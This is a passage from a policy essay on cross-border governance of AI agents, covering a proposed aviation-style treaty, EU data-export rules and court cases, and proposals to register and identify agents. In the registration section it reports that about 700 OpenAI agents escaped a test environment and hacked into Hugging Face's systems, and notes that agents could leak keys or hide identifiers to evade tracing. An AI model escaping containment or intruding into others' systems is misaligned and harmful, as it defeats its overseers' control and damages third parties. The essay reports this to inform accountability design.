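Several of the objections appear in the proposal itself. The great powers largely agreed on what they wanted from civil aviation, but they compete over AI, and some might use the organisation to learn about rivals' technology. Software is also harder to stop at a border than goods. If members must apply the bans to remain certified, the departure of one large market could lead others to leave.

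This last weakness is especially serious for agents. A trade ban works well against a small country whose airlines want to fly to New York, but much less well against a country that supplies everyone else with models. Nearly all the agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues run on American models. If the United States refused to join, the members would have to ban most of the agents their businesses use, and they would probably weaken the rule instead.

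Certification would also be awkward for the United States, because most of its AI rules come from individual states. The organisation would have to decide whether California and Delaware needed their own certificates or one national certificate could cover states with very different laws.

If a ban covered every part of an agent's supply chain, a single call to a tool on a server in an uncertified country could make the whole agent illegal to import. Agents often choose tools while they work, so a deployer could rarely prove that its agent complied. A workable rule would probably have to be limited to the model, the deployer and the tools that handle money or personal data.

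The German firm would also learn fairly little about the agent that cancelled its orders from knowing that a state had been certified. A competent regulator can miss a particular fault, as happened with the 737 MAX. State certification would therefore work better alongside tests of the agents themselves than in place of them.

### What has happened since 2023

Governments have moved only slightly towards such a body. In September 2024, an advisory group to the UN Secretary-General considered an international AI agency and decided against recommending one at that stage. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, neither of which can certify anyone.

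The two leading AI powers have also taken different positions on international AI governance. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Two months later, an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

Huw Roberts and colleagues argued in *International Affairs* in 2024 that this rivalry makes ambitious new institutions unrealistic, and that governments should strengthen and coordinate existing ones. They may well be right about the next few years. But the Soviet Union did not join ICAO until 1970, after the other members had run international aviation under the treaty for more than two decades. A treaty on agents could presumably also start without one of the great powers, unless that power supplied the models everybody used.

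### How agents differ from aircraft

Aircraft are fewer and easier to identify than AI agents. The world has roughly 30,000 airliners, each with a registration mark, and radar can follow them. Muse users alone have set up millions of agents, and a German company that receives an email from one may not be able to tell that an agent sent it.

An aircraft also has to land, and Article 16 lets the authorities search it when it does. They can prevent it from taking off again. An agent that works from a server in Ireland stays physically outside Germany, so the German police would need Ireland's help to act against it.

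It is unclear when an agent enters a country. If it enters wherever its software runs, the agent in the example entered only Ireland, and Germany would have no say. If it enters any country where it deals with a person, a company or a computer, Germany would have a say, but an agent comparing prices might enter 20 countries in a minute. A narrower rule might count only acts that bind somebody, spend money, move personal data or change records. Cancelling the orders would then count as entry into Germany, but reading a German website would not.

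It is also harder for a country to keep out foreign AI agents than foreign aircraft. Pakistan can ban Indian airlines from its airspace and see whether they comply. Germany has no comparable way to watch for foreign agents, so it would have to rely on websites, payment companies and email providers to recognise them, or on deployers to keep their agents out.

### What special authorisation could look like

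Despite these differences, the principle behind Article 8 applies quite well to AI agents. An agent whose user approves every step resembles an aircraft with a pilot and could operate abroad under ordinary law, while one that acts without such approval would need the host state's authorisation.

The line between the two would be hard to enforce. A user who clicks "approve" 50 times a day soon stops reading, and a deployer could add an approval button just to avoid the authorisation. The pilots of the 737 MAX were at the controls throughout, but they did not know what the software was doing. A treaty would therefore have to require that the user sees what the agent is about to do and has a real chance to stop it.

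It would also be impractical for every country to authorise every agent separately. EU drone rules offer a way to reduce the work. Small drones that stay below 120 metres and within sight of the pilot need no individual authorisation. For riskier flights, the operator needs authorisation from its home authority. To fly in another member state, it then needs that state to confirm only that the safety measures suit local conditions.

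For agents, a treaty could similarly let all members' agents ask questions, compare prices and make small purchases. For larger payments or cancellations, the home state would examine the agent, and each host state could then add conditions. In the example, the Delaware company would apply to an American authority, and Germany might also require the agent to contact a German firm before cancelling its order. If the agent ignored this, Germany could withdraw its authorisation the same day for all dealings with German firms, wherever the user was. Germany would need to identify the agent to enforce the withdrawal, so the treaty would probably have to include some form of registration.

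The German firm would still have to recover its €40,000 separately, as the Chicago Convention leaves compensation to other treaties and to national law.

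## The view that each bloc should set conditions for access, as in data transfer rules

A treaty on agents would protect nobody until enough states had joined it, but a bloc with a large market can act sooner. It can tell foreign companies what their agents must do to deal with its people, and decide for itself which countries' rules are good enough. The EU has controlled exports of personal data this way since the 1990s.

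### Why a large market might act alone

The EU can set conditions for access to its own market without any other government's consent, and supporters expect others to adapt to those conditions. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels Effect. A company follows EU rules everywhere if it cannot afford to lose European customers and finds one product cheaper to make than two. Other governments then often copy the rules.

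Data protection provides some evidence that conditions for access can change other countries' rules. EU approval for South Korea had been held up because the country's data protection authority was not independent. South Korea made the authority independent in 2020 and won approval the next year. Japan adopted extra rules for data that arrives from the EU, and the United States changed how its intelligence agencies treat Europeans' data. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor, counted 162 countries with data privacy laws by early 2023. Many of these laws resemble the European one, though some countries would surely have legislated anyway.

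Export conditions also prevent evasion. Max Noll argues in *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that without them, anyone could get around Europeans' data rights by moving the data abroad. The AI Act's rule on output used in the EU guards against the same kind of evasion.

Bradford argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that the EU was better placed than the United States or China to set rules for AI. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung had predicted in 2022 that parts of the AI Act would spread through the Brussels Effect, especially its rules for high-risk systems from large American companies. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, expected a smaller effect because companies can adapt many AI systems to each market. Marco Almada and Anca Radu warned that the Act might mainly export the EU's product safety methods, which protect fundamental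 rights less well. The US government objects to the whole approach. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that America would not accept foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies.

Engler's point is weaker for agents than for most software. An agent sold in Texas may deal with a German firm, so its deployer cannot easily keep a separate European version. But a company can still leave Europe out, as OpenAI at first did with Dots. Many more companies would leave out a small country that set its own conditions.

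### How personal data can leave the EU

The GDPR forbids companies to send personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) without a specific legal basis.

The simplest basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, like the one for Japan. The European Commission examines a country's laws, courts and data protection authority, and must find that its data protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Fewer than 20 countries and territories have such a decision, and the Commission can withdraw it, as it can an equivalence decision in finance.

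For other countries, most exporters use standard contractual clauses drafted by the Commission. The importer promises to protect the data, and the people the data is about can enforce many of these promises. Before sending the data, the exporter must assess whether the destination's laws and practices would prevent the importer from keeping these promises. If they would, the exporter must add safeguards, such as encryption, or not send the data.

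A multinational group can instead adopt binding corporate rules, which a data protection authority must approve, for transfers among its own companies. The GDPR also allows transfers under approved codes of conduct and certification schemes.

Finally, the rules allow narrow exceptions, including for people who explicitly consent after a warning about the risks and for transfers necessary for a person's own contract, such as booking a hotel abroad. Regulators generally expect companies to use these exceptions only occasionally.

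### The two American deals that the courts annulled

In 2013, the Austrian law student Max Schrems complained that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could collect it. Facebook relied on Safe Harbour, a European Commission decision from 2000 that allowed data transfers to American companies that promised to follow certain privacy principles.

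The CJEU struck down Safe Harbour in October 2015, in *Schrems I*. Safe Harbour's principles bound companies but not the American government, and national security demands overrode them. The Commission had made no finding that American law limited government surveillance of transferred data or gave Europeans an effective remedy against it.

The next deal, the Privacy Shield, lasted from 2016 until the CJEU struck it down in *Schrems II* in July 2020. The Court found that American surveillance law did not limit collection to what was strictly necessary. Europeans could complain to an ombudsperson, but this official was part of the State Department and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. The Court upheld the standard clauses but required exporters to check the destination's law themselves. It allowed no transition period, so more than 5,000 companies lost the Shield as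 a legal basis for transfers that day.

### The 2023 framework and the Latombe case

President Biden tried to fix both faults with an executive order in October 2022. It told the agencies to collect only what was necessary and proportionate, and it led to a Data Protection Review Court that could give them binding orders. In July 2023, the Commission approved the resulting EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The framework covers only American organisations that certify their compliance with its principles each year, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against those that break their promise. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports more than 3,700 participants.

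Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the approval. Schrems's cases had reached the CJEU through an Irish court, but Latombe sued directly, so he also had to show that the approval directly affected him (EU Law Analysis, 2025). The General Court rejected his arguments on 3 September 2025 without settling that point. In the court's view, a foreign country need not provide protection identical to the EU's, according to Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge*.

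Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), he disputes four of the General Court's conclusions:

- that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges make them independent enough;
- that an executive order can create such a court without a statute;
- that American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation if judges can review the collection afterwards;
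- that the president may secretly update the list of permitted aims for bulk collection.

The CJEU had not ruled by late November 2026. An advocate general may publish an opinion first, but Joe Jones told the Cross-Border Data Forum that judges in transfer cases have departed completely from such opinions before.

A recent US Supreme Court ruling could matter more than the appeal. On 29 June 2026, the court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. The GDPR requires the Commission to consider whether a country has an independent authority to enforce data protection. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, counts 259 places where the 2023 decision relies on the FTC, and in its *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) he calls for an orderly withdrawal. TACD (2026), a coalition of American and European consumer groups, wants the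 Commission to revoke the decision if American oversight is not independent enough. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, was more cautious. Its *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) asks the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affects the framework.

Officials on both sides told a conference in November that they saw no threat to the framework. An American official quoted by Duball argued that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises, and that complaints reach the agency only after the company, an independent dispute body and arbitrators have failed to resolve them. An opinion article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the Data Protection Review Court survives the ruling. These are fair points about how the framework works in practice, but they do little to show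 that the FTC is still independent, as EU law requires.

Noll thinks a new executive order could restore enough independence but considers this unlikely. President Trump has already dismissed members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which helps oversee the intelligence agencies. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) discusses the litigation over two of the dismissals.

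The framework remains in force for now. Schrems said in August that his lawyers were drafting a new challenge, but he had not filed it by 19 November, according to Duball. Latombe's appeal concerns a ruling based on the facts of 2023, so it probably cannot settle what *Slaughter* changed.

### What unlawful transfers have cost

In May 2023, the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion for continuing to send Facebook users' data to the United States after *Schrems II*. Meta had relied on standard clauses, which did not protect the data from the surveillance that the CJEU had criticised. The Irish authority also ordered Meta to suspend the transfers within about five months, but the European Commission approved the new framework before the deadline.

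The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €290 million in August 2024. For more than two years, Uber had sent drivers' data, including some medical and criminal records, to the United States without a valid legal basis.

In May 2025, the Irish authority fined TikTok €530 million, of which €485 million was for transferring data to China. TikTok's staff in China could view European users' data remotely, and the company had not shown that the data was as well protected there as in the EU.

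The TikTok case may be the most relevant to agents because it confirms that a transfer can occur when someone abroad views data. If the Delaware company's engineers in the United States read the records of an agent that runs in Ireland, they may be importing personal data too.

All three companies have large businesses in Europe, which makes them easier to punish than a company like Clearview AI, whose European fines remain uncollected.

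### Export rules outside the EU

China and the United States also restrict data exports, but more to protect national security. A voluntary scheme, the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, is meant to make transfers easier.

| System | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU's GDPR | Any personal data, even one person's | An adequacy decision, approved safeguards or a narrow exception |
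| China's export rules | "Important" data, or personal data above certain thresholds | A government security assessment, a standard contract or certification |
| US bulk data rule | Large sets of sensitive data, or any government-related data, going to named countries | No sales; security measures for many other deals |
| Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules | Companies that choose to join | Certification by an approved body, as well as compliance with national law |

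Since March 2024, most companies in China can export ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people a year without any of these procedures. They need a security assessment to export ordinary data on more than one million people, or sensitive data on 10,000 or more. China also exempts data needed to carry out a contract the person has made, such as a purchase from abroad or a flight booking. This exemption would cover much of what a consumer's shopping agent does.

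The American rule, in force since April 2025, originally named six countries, including China and Russia. Its thresholds depend on the type of data: it covers the precise location of more than 1,000 American devices, but financial data only for more than 10,000 people. One call to a Chinese tool server would fall far below these limits. But the rule adds up a company's dealings with the same recipient over 12 months, so a popular agent could exceed the limits without any single large transfer.

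The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, whose members include the United States, Japan and Singapore, grew out of an Asia-Pacific scheme. Companies have been able to obtain certificates since June 2025. A certificate shows that an outside body has checked a company's privacy practices, but it does not override any country's law on data exports. The European Commission judged the older Asia-Pacific version too weak to protect European data that Japanese companies pass on to other countries.

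To follow all these rules, a deployer therefore has to know where the recipient is, who controls it, and how many people's data it has already received. Few agents can work this out for a tool they have just found.

### How the GDPR already binds agents

The GDPR applies to whoever decides why and how to use personal data, regardless of the technology. The UK's data protection authority, the ICO, takes the same view under Britain's similar law, concluding in its report on agents that "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility" (quoted in Lewis Silkin, 2026). Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, applies this to data exports in its February 2026 guide. If an agent causes extra transfers, each one needs the usual safeguards. The AEPD says an organisation that cannot provide them should consider redesigning the agent or choosing another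 kind.

Regulators have also started to press companies directly. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several global companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that agents and similar tools can read. The DPC was also worried about people who write to an agent's user without knowing that software will read their messages. The companies' commitments concern training rather than data transfers, but the DPC obtained them within weeks under existing law.

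The GDPR does not apply to purely private activities, so a consumer who lets an agent read their email is usually not responsible under it, though the company that provides the agent still is.

### The call to the Indian tool server

In the running example, the Portuguese owner is the controller, the party that decides why to use the customers' data. The Delaware company supplies the entire agent, and the AEPD treats such a company as a processor, meaning that it handles data on the controller's behalf. The Indian server's owner would also be a processor if it used the data only to do its part of the task.

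Under the EDPB's guidelines, a processor that sends data abroad can be the exporter. The Delaware company is probably the exporter here, since its agent sent the data to India. But the owner remains responsible for choosing processors that follow the rules, and must be able to show a regulator that the transfer was lawful. A small business could be held responsible for an export it didn't know about.

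If the model runs in California, the agent had probably already sent the customers' data there in its requests to the model, before the export to India. That earlier transfer would be lawful if the Californian developer had joined the Data Privacy Framework or accepted the standard clauses.

Most of the legal bases do not cover the transfer to India. The Commission has not found India's protection adequate, and binding corporate rules do not apply because the server's owner is outside the Delaware company's group. The exception for contracts would cover sending a delivery address to an Indian supplier from whom a customer had ordered goods, but not using an Indian tool merely because the agent found it convenient. Explicit consent would work only if somebody had told the customers beforehand about the risks of this transfer.

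That leaves the standard clauses, which the Delaware company and the server's owner would have to sign. They would also have to assess Indian law, including the government's powers to order decryption and to exempt its own agencies from the data protection act. Encryption, a common extra safeguard, would help little because the tool has to read the data to use it.

It may be easier to send no personal data. If the tool only checks stock, the agent can send it product codes without the customers' names and addresses. The AEPD explains that a service has no role under data protection law if it receives no personal data and cannot link the request to a user.

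### When the agent chooses the tool itself

Signing clauses and assessing a country's law can take weeks, while an agent can choose a tool in a second. Under the GDPR, a processor also needs the controller's written authorisation to bring in another processor. This authorisation can be general, but the processor must then tell the controller about each new processor in advance so that the controller can object. If the agent found the Indian server during the task and sent it the customers' data straight away, the Delaware company almost certainly broke this rule, even if the server was secure.

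The AEPD recommends a whitelist of approved services, with tighter limits for particular tasks. Where necessary, the user should have to take an express action before the agent sends data to third parties. Organisations should also control updates, which can cause unplanned international transfers. These measures would have prevented the Indian transfer, but they make agents less flexible, since an agent with 50 approved tools cannot use the tens of thousands on the public marketplaces.

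As a compromise, marketplaces could publish, in a form that agents can read, each server owner's identity and country and whether the owner has signed the standard clauses. The deployer could assess each country's law in advance and let its agents call only servers in countries that passed. Each entry should be tied to the owner, not the server, because many servers are short-lived.

Regulators seem open to this kind of automation. Spain's AEPD suggests that agents could help check suppliers' contract terms, and the ICO lists "data protection compliant agents" among the opportunities it sees. But the AEPD warns against letting agents give consent automatically without some control. A person at the deployer should therefore probably approve the clauses, even if the agent checks them afterwards.

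### What an adequacy decision about agents would examine

The AI Act has no equivalent of an adequacy decision. To apply this model to agents, the EU would have to create one, and the Commission would then examine at least:

- whether the foreign country's law requires deployers to keep records, stop an agent on request and ask before irreversible actions;
- whether an independent authority can inspect deployers and switch off a dangerous agent;
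- whether someone like the German firm could obtain compensation without a long foreign lawsuit;
- whether the government can secretly order a company to change an agent's behaviour or hand over what it reads;
- what happens when an approved agent calls a tool or another agent in a country without approval.

Secret government orders would probably be the hardest issue. Both annulled data deals failed largely because of surveillance, and the stakes are higher with agents. A government that secretly controlled an agent might be able to act in the user's name as well as read the user's messages.

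Because its laws vary by state, the United States would have trouble qualifying for EU approval as a whole. The EU could instead approve individual companies that sign up, as it does for data transfers. The Delaware company would publicly promise to follow a set of rules for agents, and the FTC could treat a broken promise as deception. This would be practical, but like the data arrangement, it would depend on the FTC, whose independence is now in doubt.

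The Commission would also need evidence of how agents behave. Data adequacy decisions depend mostly on laws and institutions, which change slowly, and the GDPR requires a review only every four years. Models change much faster, so an adequacy decision on agents would need regular incident reports and a procedure for suspending the decision quickly.

### What a sudden annulment would do

When the CJEU annulled the Privacy Shield, many companies switched to standard contractual clauses and the data mostly kept flowing. Agents would need a similar fallback. Without one, every agent that relied on the annulled decision would have to stop dealing with people in the EU on the day of the judgment. Some would stop halfway through a task, for example after paying for a flight but before booking the hotel. A judgment about the United States could also stop European deployers' agents if the decision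 covered the American models they run on.

This dependence would also make the Commission reluctant to withdraw a bad decision. Noll describes the immense political interest in keeping data flowing to the United States. The Commission has found American protection adequate three times, even though the CJEU rejected the first two decisions. The pressure would be stronger if businesses needed the decision to run their daily operations.

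The EU could reduce the damage from an annulment by letting individual deployers keep operating if they accept inspections by a European authority and deposit money in Europe for victims. The law could also provide a transition period. After *Schrems I*, data protection authorities gave companies nearly four months, until the end of January 2016, and threatened coordinated enforcement after that. But the people the court wanted to protect would remain exposed during any such period. Agents that spend money or read private messages should therefore get only enough time to finish or cancel existing tasks, while those that only look up public information could get longer.

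## The view that agents should first be identified and registered

A state or bloc can enforce the conditions it sets for agents only if it knows whose agent acted. Supporters of registration therefore want to give every agent that acts in public an identifier, enter it in a register along with the person or company responsible, and leave most other rules for later.

### Why identification might come first

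On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of AI agents had hacked into part of its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). OpenAI is a large company and came forward within days. If the agents had belonged to a small operator abroad that kept quiet, Hugging Face might have had nobody to sue, and no regulator would have known whose licence to suspend.

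*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* makes the same argument in general terms. Monitoring, reputation and technical safeguards all reduce harm, but a victim can see everything an anonymous agent does and still have no one to sue.

Identification also needs less agreement than shared rules do, because states that disagree about what agents may do can still identify them in the same format. A good precedent from finance is the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for companies that regulators use in countries with very different financial laws. Governments backed it after the 2008 crisis, when banks and regulators had struggled to work out which parts of Lehman Brothers owed money to whom. More than two million companies and other bodies now have one.

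In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) observes that most work on governing AI concerns what the rules should be. She wants more attention to the legal infrastructure that makes rules workable, including registration for agents. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) similarly propose shared systems outside the agent that can tie its actions to a person.

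Few systems for identifying and registering agents exist yet. AI Frontiers, an online magazine, describes the work on them as early-stage. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

### Three proposals for a register

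Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, starts from the agents that nobody can trace. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* gives the abstract of her 2026 paper. She tests five kinds of liability law, including negligence and product liability, and finds that all of them fail when there is no identifiable developer or deployer. Making the agent a legal person would not help, because it would still have no assets and no representative to answer for it. She proposes six layers instead, drawn from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and trucking companies. In outline, they are:

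1. registration, which records who stands behind the agent;
2. identification, which means that the agent shows its identifier whenever it acts;
3. verification, so that others can check the identifier;
4. financial responsibility, or proof of money to pay for harm;
5. lifecycle traceability, a history of the agent from its creation to its retirement;
6. suspension, a way to stop it.

The fourth layer makes up for something that ships have and agents lack. A court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a victim, even if the owner is bankrupt or unknown. A seized copy of an agent would usually be worth nothing, so Rajagopalan wants the responsible party to show financial backing in proportion to what the agent may do. (Compulsory insurance is one way to provide it.)

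In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes three tiers of registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also gives it a defined legal status, with protections such as limited liability to encourage operators to join. Full registration requires a contract on how to settle disputes and a surety bond, a third party's promise to pay up to a set sum.

*How to Count AIs* proposes that agents act through a registered company, the A-corp, which is meant to establish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each act to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identity distinguishes agents by their goals, so that the law can influence them directly. Since an A-corp would hold the money and computing power that its agents need, the AI systems in charge would have a reason to obey the law and to give control only to systems that share their goals.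 The strength of that incentive depends on how future AI systems respond to losing money, which nobody knows. The German firm in the running example needs only thin identity.

| Proposal | What goes on the register | Why operators would join | What pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajagopalan | The agent and whoever stands behind it | Law-abiding firms may refuse unregistered agents | Financial backing in proportion to the agent's activities |
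| Werbach | The agent, at one of three levels | Legal protections, including limited liability | A bond, at the top level only |
| *How to Count AIs* | A company that AI systems run and people own | Limited liability at first, a legal duty later | The company's assets and, in some cases, its owners |

The two proposals differ most on whether registration should be mandatory. Werbach expects registration to give insurers the data they need, and the resulting insurance market to sustain the system without government mandates. *How to Count AIs* argues that voluntary registration would probably not be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check its credentials beforehand, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. It proposes requiring agents to show credentials and businesses to check them. Such a mandate is probably necessary across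 borders, where victims often never chose to deal with the agent.

### What an identifier has to record

Suppose the agent that cancelled the German firm's orders had been on a register. Its entry would need at least:

- the people responsible, here the Delaware company as deployer and the Portuguese owner as user;
- the agent's authority, for instance to answer customers and place orders up to €5,000, but not to cancel any;
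- an expiry date, after which the authority lapses;
- whether anyone has revoked the authority early.

When the cancellation arrived, the German firm's ordering system could have checked the entry and rejected the cancellation, and the firm would have kept its €40,000. This check is an advantage over a licence that only the authorities look at. But it would not have helped if the owner had authorised the agent to cancel orders and the agent had cancelled the wrong ones.

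The registry entry does not have to reveal the user's identity to every business. *How to Count AIs* compares the entry to a credit card. A shop can see that the card is valid, but the bank keeps the customer's details private unless a legal process compels it to disclose them.

### Copies, sub-agents and short lives

It is hard to say what the identifier should be attached to. One request can start many copies of an agent, each with a different job, and some may call models from other companies. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a task, many of which exist for only a few minutes. If an agent lasts longer, its model, instructions and memories may all be replaced over time.

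*How to Count AIs* proposes tracking permissions rather than identifying each copy. The main agent keeps the key that signs the A-corp's transactions and gives each copy a token, a digital pass with narrower powers. One copy might be allowed to read network settings, and another to spend up to $100. Each copy shows its token when it acts, so an investigator can later trace the token to the main key and then to the owner, even if the copy no longer exists.

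GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees the identifiers for companies, expects operators to issue and cancel these passes frequently, sometimes "on the fly". It warns that this may be difficult where an outside body has to approve every credential. A workable register would therefore probably list the operator and the main agent, and let the main agent issue passes to its copies.

A signature shows which key somebody used, but not who used it. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, points out that an agent could leak its key so that the signature no longer identified anyone, act through several companies, or pay a person to open an account for it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* concedes that the registered person may be a front for the one who is responsible.

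An agent can also withhold its identifier. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, are very unlikely to have shown one. Registration is much more useful for tracing ordinary agents than for catching those that are already breaking the law.

### What governments have started

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI reported its agents' part in the attack. The bill covers consumer agents, such as those that shop online. Companies that provide them would register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove them from the register for breaking the rules. The national standards institute, NIST, would choose or develop ways to verify an agent's identity, registration and actions. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a user's authorisation would have to be limited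 in scope and revocable.

The bill would give companies a good reason to register, because large platforms would have to admit registered agents on the same terms as human users. Registering companies also avoids some of the difficulty of counting agents. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when a properly identified agent exceeds its authority. The bill is before the Senate's commerce committee.

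Estonia also has a plan for agent IDs. China has gone further and built a national system, which was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, the system splits identifying information between two agencies. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the person is but not which agent is theirs, while the State Information Center knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym but not who is behind the pseudonym. Businesses that deal with the agent see neither agency's information. To identify the person, a legal authority has to compel both agencies to hand over what they hold.

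When a service requires proof of identity, the agent provides it with every call, so a revoked agent loses access at its next call. A parent agent's registration also covers any sub-agents that use the same tool server as the parent. Both features would suit an international system.

The main weakness is that only the agencies keep the two halves separate, so a government that can compel both agencies can identify anyone. The paper acknowledges this. It comes partly from organisations that run the system, including the State Information Center, and reports no results from actual use.

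### Whether states would recognise each other's identifiers

*How to Count AIs* suggests recognising foreign A-corps in the same way as foreign companies. This would be easy because such recognition guarantees little. A German court accepts that a Delaware company exists and can sign contracts, but it doesn't assume that anyone has inspected the company. The court may not learn who owns it either, since Delaware lets people form a limited liability company without naming the owners, whereas an A-corp's owners would have to be on record.

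*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* is more pessimistic. It predicts that countries will split along rule-of-law lines and build different systems because they fear different things. In the EU's digital identity wallet, users hold their own credentials and choose what to reveal. China's system hides users' identities from businesses but lets the state identify them. A third design uses cryptography to divide the secret of the user's identity among several parties, so that none can reveal it alone.

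Suppose an agent registered in Germany publishes criticism of a foreign government, which then asks Germany for the user's name. Germany would have good reason to refuse. But if it always refused such requests, the other government would have little reason to help when an agent registered in its country defrauded a German firm.

The split may still be narrower than the paper predicts. Countries that distrust each other's courts already recognise each other's companies and ships. They could also accept each other's agent identifiers as genuine, and check that they are still valid, without agreeing to reveal the people behind the agents. A German firm could then refuse a foreign agent whose authority had expired, even if the firm had no way to find out who owned the agent.

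### Flags of convenience

Shipping shows what can go wrong when operators choose their own register. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, each state sets its own conditions for registering ships, and on the high seas a ship is mostly subject to the law of the state whose flag it flies. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships, and together they register more than 40% of the world's shipping by tonnage. Companies based in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registers. Critics call the flags of open registries "flags of convenience", because owners can choose them for low taxes, cheaper crews or lenient supervision.

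The convention requires a "genuine link" between the ship and its flag state but does not define one. In a 1999 case about the tanker *Saiga*, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that other states cannot refuse to recognise a ship's nationality because the link is missing. A 1986 treaty would have required the flag state's nationals to have a share in owning or crewing its ships, but too few states ratified it for it to take effect.

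Agents could move to a lenient register far more easily than ships. In 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed letting AI agents own and run companies and bear responsibility for them. If such companies needed no human owner, an operator could register its agents there to avoid liability. States could require a real office and real assets in the country of registration, as the EU does for crypto companies. But, as with Cyprus and its brokers, that country would have little reason to enforce that requirement strictly.

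An open register can be a good one. Liberian and Marshallese ships usually do well in inspections, partly because a register with a poor record loses customers. This pressure exists only because other countries inspect the ships.

### Inspection by port states

In 1978, the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European countries agreed to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships in their ports under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. In recent years, its members have carried out roughly 17,000 inspections a year and detained around 4% of the ships. They publish each flag's record and inspect ships more often if their flag has a poor one. An owner who picks a badly run register therefore risks delays, and a ship that inspectors detain repeatedly can lose access to the members' ports.

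For an agent, the closest equivalent to a port is a company it needs in order to operate, such as a cloud provider, a payment company or a large platform. Rajagopalan would treat an unregistered agent as a "stateless vessel" that any law-abiding provider could refuse to serve. States could also copy the shipping practice of publishing records on each register. If other countries had to block an unusually large share of one register's agents, payment companies could check agents from that register more closely.

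Broughel, a critic of such schemes, notes that the burden would fall on these companies rather than on the agent. They would face penalties for dealing with the wrong agent, so many would probably turn away harmless ones. Pearson also mentions gaps, such as small cloud providers under foreign law and people who run free models on their own computers. Unlike a ship, which has to dock somewhere to unload, an agent on a private computer can send a million fraudulent emails without buying anything.

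Ships also have a permanent hull to inspect. Each large merchant ship has a number from the International Maritime Organization that stays with the hull for life, so changing names and flags does not hide the ship for long. In April 2025, Estonia detained the tanker *Kiwala* for sailing without a valid flag. That September, French forces boarded the same ship, by then renamed *Boracay*.

Unlike a ship, an agent has no physical structure by which a register can identify it. After a suspension, its operator could copy the model, instructions and memory to another server and register the copy as a new agent with a clean record. American trucking has a similar problem with "chameleon carriers", companies that reopen under another name after regulators shut them down. Regulators look for them by comparing owners, addresses and vehicles. A register of agents should likewise link each agent's record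 to the people behind it, so that a banned operator could not start again with a new identifier.

### Agents that follow the law by design

Since registration does little to stop an agent from doing harm, some researchers want to build obedience to law into the agent. O'Keefe et al. (2025) argue that in high-stakes settings, such as government, agents should obey a broad set of legal requirements, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. A "law-following" agent would be loyal to its user only within those limits. According to The Regulatory Review, such an agent could track changes in the law and ask for help in difficult cases.

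Training agents to refuse illegal acts would be useful where no court can reach the operator, because the agent would refuse before anyone had to sue. It would also work for an unregistered agent, provided that the developer had trained it well and the user had not removed the training.

However, the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* identifies a gap in the legal theory. The law places duties on persons, and since an AI agent is not a person, it currently has no law to break. O'Keefe and his co-authors would therefore place legal duties directly on agents without making them persons. Each country that wanted such agents would have to create these duties in its own law, or developers would have to train agents to act as if a human were in their place.

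An agent that obeyed only criminal and constitutional law might not have helped the German firm much. It could still have cancelled the order, because a wrongly cancelled order is usually a breach of contract rather than a crime. If the agent's list had included data protection law, it might have refused to send the customers' data to India.

### Whose law the agent would follow

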